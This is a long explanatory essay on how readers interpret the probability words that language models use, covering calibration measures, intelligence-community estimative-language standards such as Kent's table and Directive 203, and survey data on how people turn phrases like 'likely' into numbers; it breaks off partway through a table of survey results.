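# Whether people understand language models' verbal confidence as intended

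## How a statement of confidence passes from model to reader

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting it one piece at a time. Their answers often include words that express confidence or doubt. A probability word is a word or phrase that states how likely something is, such as "likely" or "almost certain". A hedge is any wording that weakens commitment to a claim, so "possibly" is both a probability word and a hedge, while "it seems to me" is only a hedge. The output goes to an overseer, meaning anyone who must decide whether to accept, check or reject it, from an ordinary user to a professional reviewer.

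Readers usually have little besides the wording from which to judge a model's confidence. They see the generated text but not the probabilities the model computed while producing it, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). So it matters whether model and reader attach the same degree of certainty to the same word.

### One answer, followed from start to finish

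Suppose a property manager asks a model whether a lease lets a tenant leave early without a penalty. The model's internal confidence, which is the probability implied by its computations that its answer is right, is 60%. It writes that the tenant can "likely" do so, and the manager reads this as a 75% chance.

Looking up the clause takes 15 minutes, and sorting out a wrong answer later takes 50. Checking saves time on average when the chance of error is above 15/50, or 0.30, so the manager checks any answer that seems to have less than a 0.70 chance of being right. This one seems to have a 0.75 chance, so the manager skips the check.

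Skipping the check was a small mistake. If the true chance of a correct answer is 0.60, skipping loses 0.40 × 50 = 20 minutes on average, while the check takes 15. The manager thought the average loss was 12.5 minutes. In a hundred such answers, about 40 errors get through instead of the 25 the manager expected, and the text contains no sign of the problem.

The confidence passed through three links on its way from the model to the decision:

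1. the wording link, from internal confidence to words;
2. the reading link, from words to a probability in the reader's mind;
3. the action link, from that probability to what the reader does.

Each can fail while the other two hold. The wording link fails if the model writes "almost certainly" at 0.60, since even a reader with a perfect grasp of the phrase will then come away with the wrong number. It fails less visibly if the model writes "likely" at 0.35 and at 0.95 alike. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" for this reason. Across the 30 models they tested, reported confidence often bunched into a narrow band near the top of the scale, and no reader can recover differences that the model left out. (They asked for a score from 0 to 10. A handful of probability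 words leaves even less room.)

The reading link fails if the model consistently writes "likely" when its confidence is 60% but readers take the word to mean 75%. Readers may also differ from one another. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

The action link can fail if the manager reads the word as exactly 0.60 but skips the check out of haste. There may also be nothing useful to do with the number. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) matched the wording of explanations to the model's confidence. Participants got better at judging whether the model was right, but their own answers did not improve. Most of them lacked expertise in the subjects, so a participant who spotted a doubtful answer had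 little to replace it with.

Failures can also cancel out. If the model writes "almost certainly" when its confidence is 0.60, and a sceptical manager discounts the phrase to 0.60, the manager still makes the check as they should. A good decision is therefore weak evidence that each step worked, and the failures stop cancelling out when a more trusting reader takes over.

### Internal, expressed and perceived confidence

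Expressed confidence is the degree of certainty the model's words convey. Perceived confidence is a reader's estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Papers use various names for these. Steyvers and colleagues contrast "model confidence" with "human confidence". *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) contrasts internal certainty with "linguistic assertiveness".

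Expressed confidence is the hardest of the three quantities to measure, because a word like "likely" does not specify a number. Researchers commonly get a number by asking people to rate the wording, or by having a second model imitate such ratings. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model, whose ratings of short texts correlated at 0.88 with human ratings. This approach is sensible, but the measured value is often an average person's reading of the words, so a study of the wording link already assumes something about the reading link. Perceived confidence, by contrast, belongs to a particular reader and also depends on whatever else influences that reader, including prior knowledge of the subject.

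Internal confidence needs estimating too, and there are two main ways to do it.

One way to measure a model's confidence is to use its token probabilities. A token is a word or part of a word, and at each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, researchers take the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to sum to one. If the raw values are 0.48, 0.16, 0.10 and 0.06, their sum is 0.80, and the model's confidence in A is 0.48/0.80 = 0.60. For short free-form answers, Steyvers and colleagues showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and compared the probabilities of those two replies.

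Longer answers are harder to score because multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of that exact text, which shrinks as the text grows. Researchers therefore often use an average per token (the geometric mean). An answer of ten tokens with probability 0.95 each scores 0.60 by multiplication and 0.95 by the average. Neither figure is exactly the probability that the answer is right, because a model can spread its probability over several wordings of the same correct claim.

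The other way is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. If the model answers that the tenant may leave in six of ten samples, the estimate is 0.60. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) do this for each sentence. They draw further responses, have another model judge which of them contradict the original sentence, and subtract the contradicting share from one. This method doesn't require token probabilities, but it measures stability, so a model that repeats the same mistake every time will score 1.

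These estimates can disagree about the same text. Gani and colleagues applied three methods to the step-by-step reasoning of QwQ-32B, an open model, on a set of expert-level questions. Average internal confidence was 0.82 using the model's hidden states, 0.61 using token probabilities and 0.70 using resampling. These levels are not strictly comparable because the token-based score involves an arbitrary rescaling, but the methods also differed in how their rankings of the texts compared with the confidence expressed in the wording. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models also gave an answer higher confidence when the prompt presented it as their own than when it came from the user. A figure like the 0.60 in the lease example is thus an estimate that depends on the method, and it would be a stretch to treat it as a belief the model holds internally.

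### Calibration and discrimination

Even a faithfully reported 0.60 helps the overseer only if it is related to whether the answer is correct. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the share of answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 60 in 100 of the answers it gives at 0.60 will be correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

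A source of answers can be well calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers, and vice versa. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. A model that reports 0.99 for every right answer and 0.95 for every wrong one discriminates perfectly, but an overseer who takes its numbers at face value will check nothing.

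Ten hypothetical answers can illustrate the usual measures. Three of the four answers given with a confidence of 0.9 are right, as are three of the six given with a confidence of 0.6.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

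Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. The 0.9 bin has an accuracy of 0.75 and the 0.6 bin an accuracy of 0.50, so ECE = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.12. A perfect score is zero. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and its value can change with the choice of bins. It is also easy to manipulate. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that a classifier can score zero by giving every case the same overall average.

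The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in full) measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one.

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{+}N_{-}} \sum_{i=1}^{N_{+}} \sum_{j=1}^{N_{-}} I(c_i > c_j)$$

$N_{+}$ and $N_{-}$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, $c_i$ and $c_j$ are their confidences, and $I$ is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ten answers make 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 9 pairs and the lower in 3, and the other 12 are ties. By convention a tie counts as half a win, so AUC = (9 + 6)/24 = 0.625. Applied literally, the formula would count ties as losses and give 0.375.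 How ties are counted matters more for words than for numbers, because any two answers marked "likely" are tied.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81; at 0.6 the figures are 0.16 and 0.36. The ten answers total 2.40, for a score of 0.24, and lower is better. Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities.

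The Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes how to split it into parts. For the ten answers, miscalibration adds 0.015, the separation between the two groups subtracts 0.015, and the 60% share of right answers contributes 0.24, for a total of 0.24. If all ten answers had carried a confidence of 0.6, ECE would be 0, AUC would be 0.5, and the Brier score would still be 0.24. But the manager with the 0.70 rule would have to check all ten answers, instead of checking six and letting one error through.

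All three measures compare confidence, whether internal, expressed or perceived, with the truth. They don't test whether one kind of confidence agrees with another. For the wording link, the agreement between internal and expressed confidence is called faithfulness, which Gani and colleagues score as one minus the absolute difference between the two. If raters put "likely" at 0.75 and the model's internal confidence is 0.60, faithfulness is 0.85. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a model can have either faithfulness or calibration without the other. For example, a model that has an internal confidence of 0.9 and says so, but is right half the time, is faithful but badly calibrated.

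### What "as intended" can mean

Did the property manager misunderstand the model? That depends on what "likely" was supposed to convey, and there are at least three candidates.

The most direct reference is the model's internal confidence. On this view, the manager should have taken the statement to mean 0.60. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) treats internal confidence as the reference and trains models to state percentages that match it. Zhang and colleagues use token probabilities only as a second signal for comparison, and say explicitly that these are not the true uncertainty.

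A second candidate is the meaning the model gives the word when asked. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give each of eleven expressions a number from 0 to 100. If the model in the lease example answers 75 for "likely", the manager understood the word exactly as the model defines it, and the fault lies in the wording link, because the model chose a word that was too strong by its own definition. However, a model's answer may not match how it uses the word. Liu and Cohan measure usage by averaging a model's internal confidence over the sentences in which it writes a given word, but this average is informative only if the model uses the word fairly consistently.

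Developers also have intentions for how their models express confidence. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's behaviour, and its honesty section lists "calibrated" among the properties it asks for, according to the blogger thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. The 2025 version includes "Express uncertainty" among its defaults, according to thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Neither instruction by itself settles what number "likely" stands for. A developer could settle it with a lexicon that gives each probability word a number or a range. But if the lexicon assigned "likely" to everything from 0.55 to 0.80, the model could correctly use the word to mean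 0.60, the manager could correctly read it as 0.75, and the check would still not happen.

Internal confidence is the most useful of these standards for an overseer deciding whether to check an answer, provided it is reasonably calibrated. The model's own definitions and the developer's lexicon are ways to communicate it.

Different kinds of evidence concern different links. Intelligence services faced problems with the reading link long before language models existed, and tried to solve them with lexicons that define probability words. Experiments in which people put numbers on such words test the same link, and asking models for the same kind of numbers shows whether models and people give the words the same meanings. Comparisons of a model's wording with its internal confidence test the wording link. Studies in which people judge whether real model answers are right test the wording and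 reading links together, so a gap could come from either. Only experiments that record whether people accept, check or reject an answer test the action link. Studies that retrain models to choose different words test whether changing the model can repair the wording and reading links.

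## Standards for estimative language in intelligence services

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate stated that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union and its satellites "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked a member of the board behind the estimate what odds the board had in mind. The member said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his colleagues had read the phrase as meaning much lower odds.

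The board member was Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who had joined the CIA and who told the story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). Afterwards he asked his colleagues on the board what odds they had meant when they agreed to the sentence. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. The reader had misunderstood the phrase, but the board had also never settled on a single judgement for it to express, which disturbed Kent more. The Yugoslavia paper was the twenty-ninth in its series, and he wondered whether the board had spent five months agreeing on sentences without agreeing on what they meant.

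Intelligence services call wording that states likelihood and confidence *estimative language*. Most of the later rules for it are meant to prevent a misunderstanding like the one in 1951, when a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility" and officials took the phrase to mean very different odds.

### Kent's table

Kent partly blamed the word "possible", which applies to anything that is neither certain nor ruled out. He and a fellow board member, Max Foster, wanted to reserve it for important matters on which analysts could give no odds at all. Their first rule was that nobody should modify the word. Phrases such as "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility" suggest odds without committing the writer to any.

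For everything else they wanted a lexicon. They first chose eleven phrases and assigned a number to each, but saw that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. They then started from the numbers instead and kept only five grades.

| Kent's term | Chance | Implied range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
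| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

The table has no term for a 15% chance. Kent listed "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which the table centres on 30%, but in a note to readers he explained "unlikely" as a chance of about one in four.

Kent also saw a problem with the lower half of the scale that changing the ranges cannot fix. A 30% chance of something dangerous is highly significant, but a writer who follows the chart and calls it "improbable" will probably sound more dismissive than intended. Kent advised using a few more words in such cases.

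The vocabulary also accumulated synonyms. Kent recalled that "we believe" entered it early through General Smith, then head of the CIA, whom no drafter was in a position to correct. By 1964 "we believe" was treated as equivalent to "probable", which made "we believe it likely that" ambiguous. If each phrase means a 75% chance, multiplying them gives 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56, hardly better than even. Kent thought writers almost never meant this. They added "we believe" because "likely" alone felt immodest, so he would have ruled that only "likely" expressed the odds. The same ambiguity arises when a chatbot writes "I think it's likely".

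### Poets and mathematicians

Some colleagues liked the chart, some laughed at it, and some opposed it on principle. Kent called the last group "poets", which he admitted he meant as a mild reproach, and his own side "mathematicians". He said the poets believed that writing about speculative matters could convey only a general sense. One of them accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision".

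Kent could not answer one of the poets' arguments, that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers. A reader who takes "probable" as a general impression will not know that the writer meant 75%, however carefully the writer chose the word. Kent accepted the point and added, "I am not reconciled; I deplore it."

The mathematicians also disagreed among themselves. Interpreters of aerial photographs defined their terms strictly, but their "possible" corresponded to Kent's "probable" and their "probable" to his "almost certain". An official who received papers from both offices would have misunderstood at least one office, even though each used its words consistently.

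Kent gave up on getting an agreed vocabulary, or on printing the chart in the back of every estimate, and resorted to pestering his colleagues. The editors of a later reprint wrote that his efforts at quantification "did not prevail". His essay appeared alongside *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey by his colleague David Wark, which found that people broadly agreed on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents but disagreed widely about much of the rest. Later experimenters have tested this agreement far more carefully and have given readers printed scales.

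### Directive 203

A compulsory scale came half a century later, after another failure, the American intelligence agencies' wrong judgment in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. McMahon (2024) traces the current rules to that failure in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*. Congress passed a reform law in 2004, and the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, wrote standards for analysis that became Intelligence Community Directive 203.

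ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts who express a likelihood to use one of two sets of terms. The directive dates from 2007, and this version replaced the earlier one on 2 January 2015.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
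| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale stops at 1% and 99%, so it has no word for certainty. Because neighbouring ranges share an endpoint, an 80% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Neither set of terms includes "possible".

ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets of terms. A reader who sees "likely" on one page and "probable" on the next may look for a difference that the analyst did not intend. A paper that mixes them must include a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing.

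Analysts may also state their analytic confidence in a judgement, such as "high confidence", which describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind it are, not how likely the event is. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

The directive's most ambitious requirement, listed under accuracy, is that the message a customer receives "should be the one the analyst intended to send". Customers are the officials who read the analysis. This makes analysts responsible for how readers understand their words as well as for the words they choose. By this standard, "serious possibility" would have been an inaccurate judgement in 1951 whatever happened to Yugoslavia. However, the reviews ODNI requires cover the written product, and the directive does not require anyone to ask customers what they understood.

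Later amendments did not change the scale. An amendment of 21 December 2022 (McMahon gives the same date) reorganised the office that hears complaints about bias and politicisation. The latest amendment requires agencies to train their analysts in the standards every year. Congress had ordered such training in a law of 23 December 2022, whose text CustomsMobile reproduces. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes Directive 203 and carries a notice that ODNI is reviewing its policies for compliance with instructions from the executive.

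### Other scales

Analysts in Britain use a "probability yardstick" issued by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the official responsible for analytic standards across government. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) set out its own scale in a 2010 guidance note for its authors. All three scales use "likely" and "unlikely", but with different probability ranges.

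| | US directive | British yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top term | almost certain, 95–99% | almost certain, 95–100% | virtually certain, 99–100% |
| Very or highly likely | 80–95% | 80–90% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–75% | 66–100% |
| Middle term | roughly even chance, 45–55% | realistic possibility, 40–50% | about as likely as not, 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 25–35% | 0–33% |
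| Very or highly unlikely | 5–20% | 10–20% | 0–10% |
| Bottom term | almost no chance, 1–5% | remote chance, 0–5% | exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |

The American scale covers every probability from 1% to 99%. The British scale leaves gaps between its ranges, so an analyst whose estimate is 78% has to adjust it up or down to fit a term. The IPCC's ranges overlap by design. "Likely" sets a minimum probability but no maximum, so anything "very likely" is also "likely".

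These differences matter most near the middle of the probability scale. A 40% chance of an invasion is "unlikely" under the American standard and "a realistic possibility" under the British one, which uses the kind of modified "possibility" that Kent wanted to forbid. The 60% answer in the earlier lease example would be "likely" under both intelligence standards and "about as likely as not" under the climate panel's. A language model learns from text written under all of these conventions, and from far more text written under none, so its training gives it no particular reason to settle on one.

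### Likelihood and analytic confidence

The IPCC also combines likelihood and confidence in a single statement, which American analysts are not allowed to do. In its 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, it wrote that warming was "likely" to reach that level between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate, and attached "high confidence" to that statement. The panel bases confidence on the evidence and on how much experts agree about it.

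An overseer would benefit from knowing the basis for a model's estimate as well as the likelihood it gives. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a lease allows the tenant to leave early. It might have read the lease and found an ambiguous clause, or it might never have seen the lease and be relying on what leases usually contain. The likelihood is the same in both cases. But if the model hasn't seen the lease, the manager can probably settle the matter by reading it for 15 minutes, whereas if the clause is ambiguous, the manager may read it and still be unsure.

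A study that National Intelligence University researchers completed around 2019, and ODNI released in 2024, found that the 2007 directive told analysts to state their level of confidence without defining the levels. Most American agencies settled on high, moderate and low, but disagreed about the criteria. All gave most weight to the quality of sources. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that an adversary was deceiving them. "Moderate confidence" could therefore be based on different criteria depending on which agency wrote it. The researchers also noticed an apparent drift towards "moderate" for most products.

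Officials who received intelligence assessments complained. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director at ODNI, told analysts to state likelihood and confidence separately, and the 2015 directive banned combining them in one sentence. The researchers judged that the ban had not ended the confusion, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018. The directive lists some possible bases for confidence, such as the quantity and quality of sources, but gives no criteria for distinguishing high confidence from moderate confidence.

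Putting probability and confidence in separate sentences may not be enough, because the two are not independent. In one of the study's invented examples, "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" is followed by moderate confidence, which makes sense. In the other, the invasion is "almost certain" but confidence in that judgement is low. The reader can't tell what to believe, since poor evidence should have pulled the probability away from the extreme. The researchers asked readers to vote on whether to improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it, or do nothing.

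### The scale in daily use

In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst reports having written and edited thousands of assessments, of which "a tiny percentage" used the directive's framework. By this account, analysts wrote "likely" and "unlikely" because those words worked, without consulting the ranges. Much of the most useful analysis went out by email or telephone, where nobody used the seven-point scale. The former analyst calls the tool "restrictive and cumbersome" and proposes replacing its seven bands with four.

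This is one person's recollection, and part of the complaint is overstated. Analysts only have to choose a band, and "likely" is 25 percentage points wide, whereas the author objects that they have to judge probability in steps of five points. The debates the author sat through about "likely" versus "very likely" are a better argument for fewer bands. The author also says it would have been enough for the customer to know that an event was "likely, and more than probable", but in Directive 203 "likely" and "probable" mean the same thing. If someone with that much experience ranks one above the other, customers presumably do so too.

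The DoD Inspector General (2023) found that several military intelligence organisations had not trained newly hired and military analysts in the directive's standards during the COVID-19 pandemic. One of them, US Cyber Command, also had no internal programme for reviewing its analytic products. The inspectors warned that some analysts might not know the standards. An analyst who has never seen the table will still write "likely", and readers cannot tell from the text that the word does not have its official meaning.

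### Words or numbers

An obvious alternative to verbal estimates is a number such as "65%". Kent pointed out that odds can be expressed in numbers, as bookmakers do, or in rougher verbal equivalents, and that his office was avoiding the numbers and misusing the words. In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for likelihood and letters for confidence in the sources. It dropped the trial, though some of its later papers still gave chances out of ten.

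Opponents of numerical probabilities mostly object to false precision. The evidence on a foreign leader's intentions rarely supports a distinction between 60% and 65%, and a number may look like the result of a calculation when it is somebody's judgement. Kent used a version of this argument against his own eleven-grade table.

Another, less respectable motive for vagueness is to avoid being proved wrong. Kent described how analysts facing a hard judgement use "apparently", "suggests" or "reportedly", which sound like estimates but commit them to nothing. An analyst who warns of a "serious possibility" of war is right if war breaks out and not wrong if it doesn't, and nobody can compute a Brier score for such a phrase. Under ODNI's directive, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to lower their risk of being wrong, and they should write clearly enough for others to check their accuracy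 later.

The cost of replacing numbers with words can be calculated. Suppose the true chance of an event is $p$, and a word leads the reader to use the midpoint of its range, $m$. The expected Brier score is then

$$p(1-m)^2 + (1-p)m^2 = p(1-p) + (p-m)^2$$

The first term on the right is the forecaster's score for stating $p$ itself. The second is the loss from rounding. If probabilities are spread evenly over a range of width $w$, this loss averages $w^2/12$. For "likely" in the American scale, which has a width of 0.25, that is about 0.005. The average over all seven ranges is about 0.003, and it rises to 0.020 with only two terms, "likely" and "unlikely". So a seven-term lexicon should lose fairly little, provided the reader takes each term to mean the midpoint of its range.

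In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from a tournament on world events to match common sets of verbal expressions, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. They then scored both versions against what happened. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The result did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular scoring rule, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. This is strong evidence against the claim that anything finer than "likely" is noise, at least for people who practise making numerical forecasts and see how they turn out. It is weaker evidence about analysts who have never checked their forecasts against outcomes. The study also measured only the precision lost by rounding, so any errors from readers attaching the wrong number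 to a word would add to the loss.

A small loss of accuracy matters only for some decisions. The property manager checks any answer with less than a 0.70 chance of being right, and that threshold falls inside the American range for "likely". Using the midpoint of 0.675, the manager would check every "likely" answer. If an answer's true chance is 0.78, this wastes 4 minutes on average, since the check takes 15 minutes and skipping it would lose an average of 0.22 × 50 = 11. With a threshold of 0.50, using the word would waste no time, because every probability in the range leads to the same choice. A lexicon works well when its boundaries fall where its readers' decisions change. Intelligence services know roughly who their readers are but cannot know all their thresholds, and they would not need to if they gave numerical probabilities.

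### Rules for AI-written analysis

The agencies are adopting generative AI quickly. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, 2026). Directive 203 does not mention such tools. McMahon, a government analyst, argued in 2024 that it should, and drafted a paragraph that would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence.

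McMahon also worked out what an AI tool would need to do to meet two of the directive's nine tradecraft standards, separating evidence from judgement and considering alternatives. For example, it would have to cite its sources and report that a driver ran red lights before describing the driving as evasive. He chose those two because they were the easiest to test with a simple tool, and did not cover the standard on uncertainty. Applying the same approach to that standard would mean checking whether a tool uses "likely" only for probabilities between 55% and 80%, explains the sources of its uncertainty, and keeps likelihood separate from confidence in the evidence.

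Under ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as Directive 505, staff remain responsible for analysis they derive from AI and must be able to challenge and reject the AI's output. Agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced data, for instance with a watermark, unless secrecy or operations prevent it. Where relevant, agencies must design and deploy AI so that staff can meet the standards of Directive 203. Agencies must also audit their systems' performance periodically, though the directive does not mention calibration. According to Federal News Network, a separate standard of December 2024 covers how analysts cite public and commercial information, including AI-powered services.

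Most of Directive 505 does not apply when an agency lawfully uses an AI system that is free to the public, on the same terms as the public and without modifying it. An analyst who asks an ordinary free chatbot a question could therefore fall largely outside the directive, although Directive 203 would still govern the finished paper.

All these rules rely on a human analyst between the model and the customer. This is sensible if the analyst judges the probability independently. If the analyst merely keeps the model's "likely" while editing a draft, the published word officially means 55–80%, whatever the model's internal confidence was. Time pressure increases this risk. Edmondson, in *Judgment Under tempo*, warns that digital systems which reward speed and legibility can make "epistemic restraint" harder to sustain. The former analyst in The Cipher Brief suggests a safer use, in which analysts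 reach their own estimate first and then compare it with a model's. When asked about a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine on the former analyst's proposed scale, ChatGPT answered "Possible (30–50%)". Supplying the scale with the question makes clear what the word means but does not show that the probability is accurate.

Outside government, most chatbot users have no analyst between them and the model. They also lack the things that make Directive 203 workable at all. The directive defines its terms in a published table, but a chatbot normally says "likely" without providing one. Intelligence agencies train their analysts, though unevenly, and review a sample of their papers against the same standards. A developer can also train a model to follow a lexicon, and can test its answers in bulk more cheaply than an agency can review papers, but usually nobody checks a particular answer before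 the user reads it.

Intelligence analysts also have different readers from chatbots. An analyst writes for a limited group of officials who see many papers from the same source, so they can learn its conventions and complain about them, as they did about confidence levels. A chatbot uses the same word with readers as different as nurses and schoolchildren, and seldom finds out how they interpreted it. The 1951 misunderstanding came to light because a reader happened to ask Kent what odds he had in mind. A user who asks a chatbot the same question will get a number, but the model generates it after the fact, and it may not match the internal confidence behind the original word.

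## How people turn probability words into numbers

Kent asked his colleagues what odds they had meant by "serious possibility". Psychologists have since turned his question into a standard experiment, in which they show people a probability word that somebody else wrote and ask what number it stands for. Participants don't need to know whether the statement containing the word is true, so the experiment tests only how they interpret the word.

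### How the experiments work

In the simplest studies, participants write a percentage beside each phrase on a list. Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, collected such numbers from 188 people for 41 phrases.

A single number doesn't show the range of probabilities a word can cover. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, therefore used three tasks. In the first, participants gave the number that best represented each expression, and in the second, the range of numbers it could cover. In the third, they chose the expressions that suited 5%, 10% and so on up to 95%. The results were highly consistent across tasks, so the choice of task probably matters little.

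Some researchers collect a *membership function*, a curve showing how well a word fits each probability. A participant rates many values between 0% and 100%, and might call 75% a perfect case of "likely", 60% a fair one and 40% not a case at all. The peak of the curve is that person's best number for the word, and the distance between the lowest and highest acceptable values is the word's spread. The spread can be wide even for one reader. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2022) reports that the legal phrase "reasonable doubt" covers about 40 percentage points for the average person.

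### Averages barely move

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) compiles the averages from 20 studies of 52 expressions. The participants were mostly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. The science writers answered Mosteller and Youtz's own survey, described in *Numerical Meanings of Probabilistic Expressions* (2006). Of 637 members of a professional association, 238 replied. Half received the expressions in order from high probability to low, and half from low to high.

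For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between groups, and order had small effects. "Always" averaged 98%, "certain" 95%, and "never" and "impossible" 1% each.

Mosteller and Youtz also found a rule of thumb for modifiers. "Very" halves the distance between a word's value and the nearer end of the scale. Negation also halves that distance, but puts the result at the opposite end. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points from certainty, "very likely" should be 15 points away, at 85%. "Unlikely" should be 15 points from impossibility, at 15%, and "very unlikely" should be half that, at 7.5%.

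These values fit the data well. Petridis and colleagues, who used Mosteller and Youtz's averages as their human benchmark, report that "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 and "very likely" and "very unlikely" to 93. The rule gives 85 and 92.5. "Probable" and "improbable" add up to 84, so by the same reasoning they are at about 68% and 16%.

In *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022) pooled 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 and estimated average probabilities for 35 expressions, each covered by at least four studies. The averages range from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50% and "reasonably possible" at 62%. The 7% is higher than Mosteller and Youtz's 1%, but the two results don't conflict, because the 7% comes from five studies and has a standard error of 3.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 0 to 14%.

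The studies differed by more than chance would explain for 29 of the 35 expressions. Vogel and colleagues still describe their list as a consensus across studies, which seems fair for the order of the words but slightly overstated for their exact values.

The largest set of interpretations comes from an online quiz by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski. Respondents saw 19 phrases in random order and gave each a number from 0 to 100 (Kucharski, *CAPphrase*, 2026). In *Tidy Tuesday*, Thimons (2026) calculated averages and spreads from all 5,174 respondents. The last column of the table below shows the range of the middle 80% of answers.

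| Phrase | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | 10th–90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 94.0 | 95 | 5.8 | 90–99 |
| Highly likely | 85.3 | 90 | 10.9 | 75–95 |
| Likely | 72.6 | 75 | 10.3 | 60–85 |
| Probable | 71.4 | 75 | 12.0 | 60–85 |
| Realistic possibility | 57.0 | 60 | 20.5 | 25–80 |
| About even | 50.0 | 50 | 3.7 | 50–50 |
| Might happen | 40.0 | 40 | 17.7 | 15–60 |
| Unlikely | 19.0 | 20 | 11.3 | 5–30 |
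| Improbable | 13.4 | 10 | 11.6 | 1–30 |
| Highly unlikely | 9.2 | 5 | 12.4 | 1–20 |

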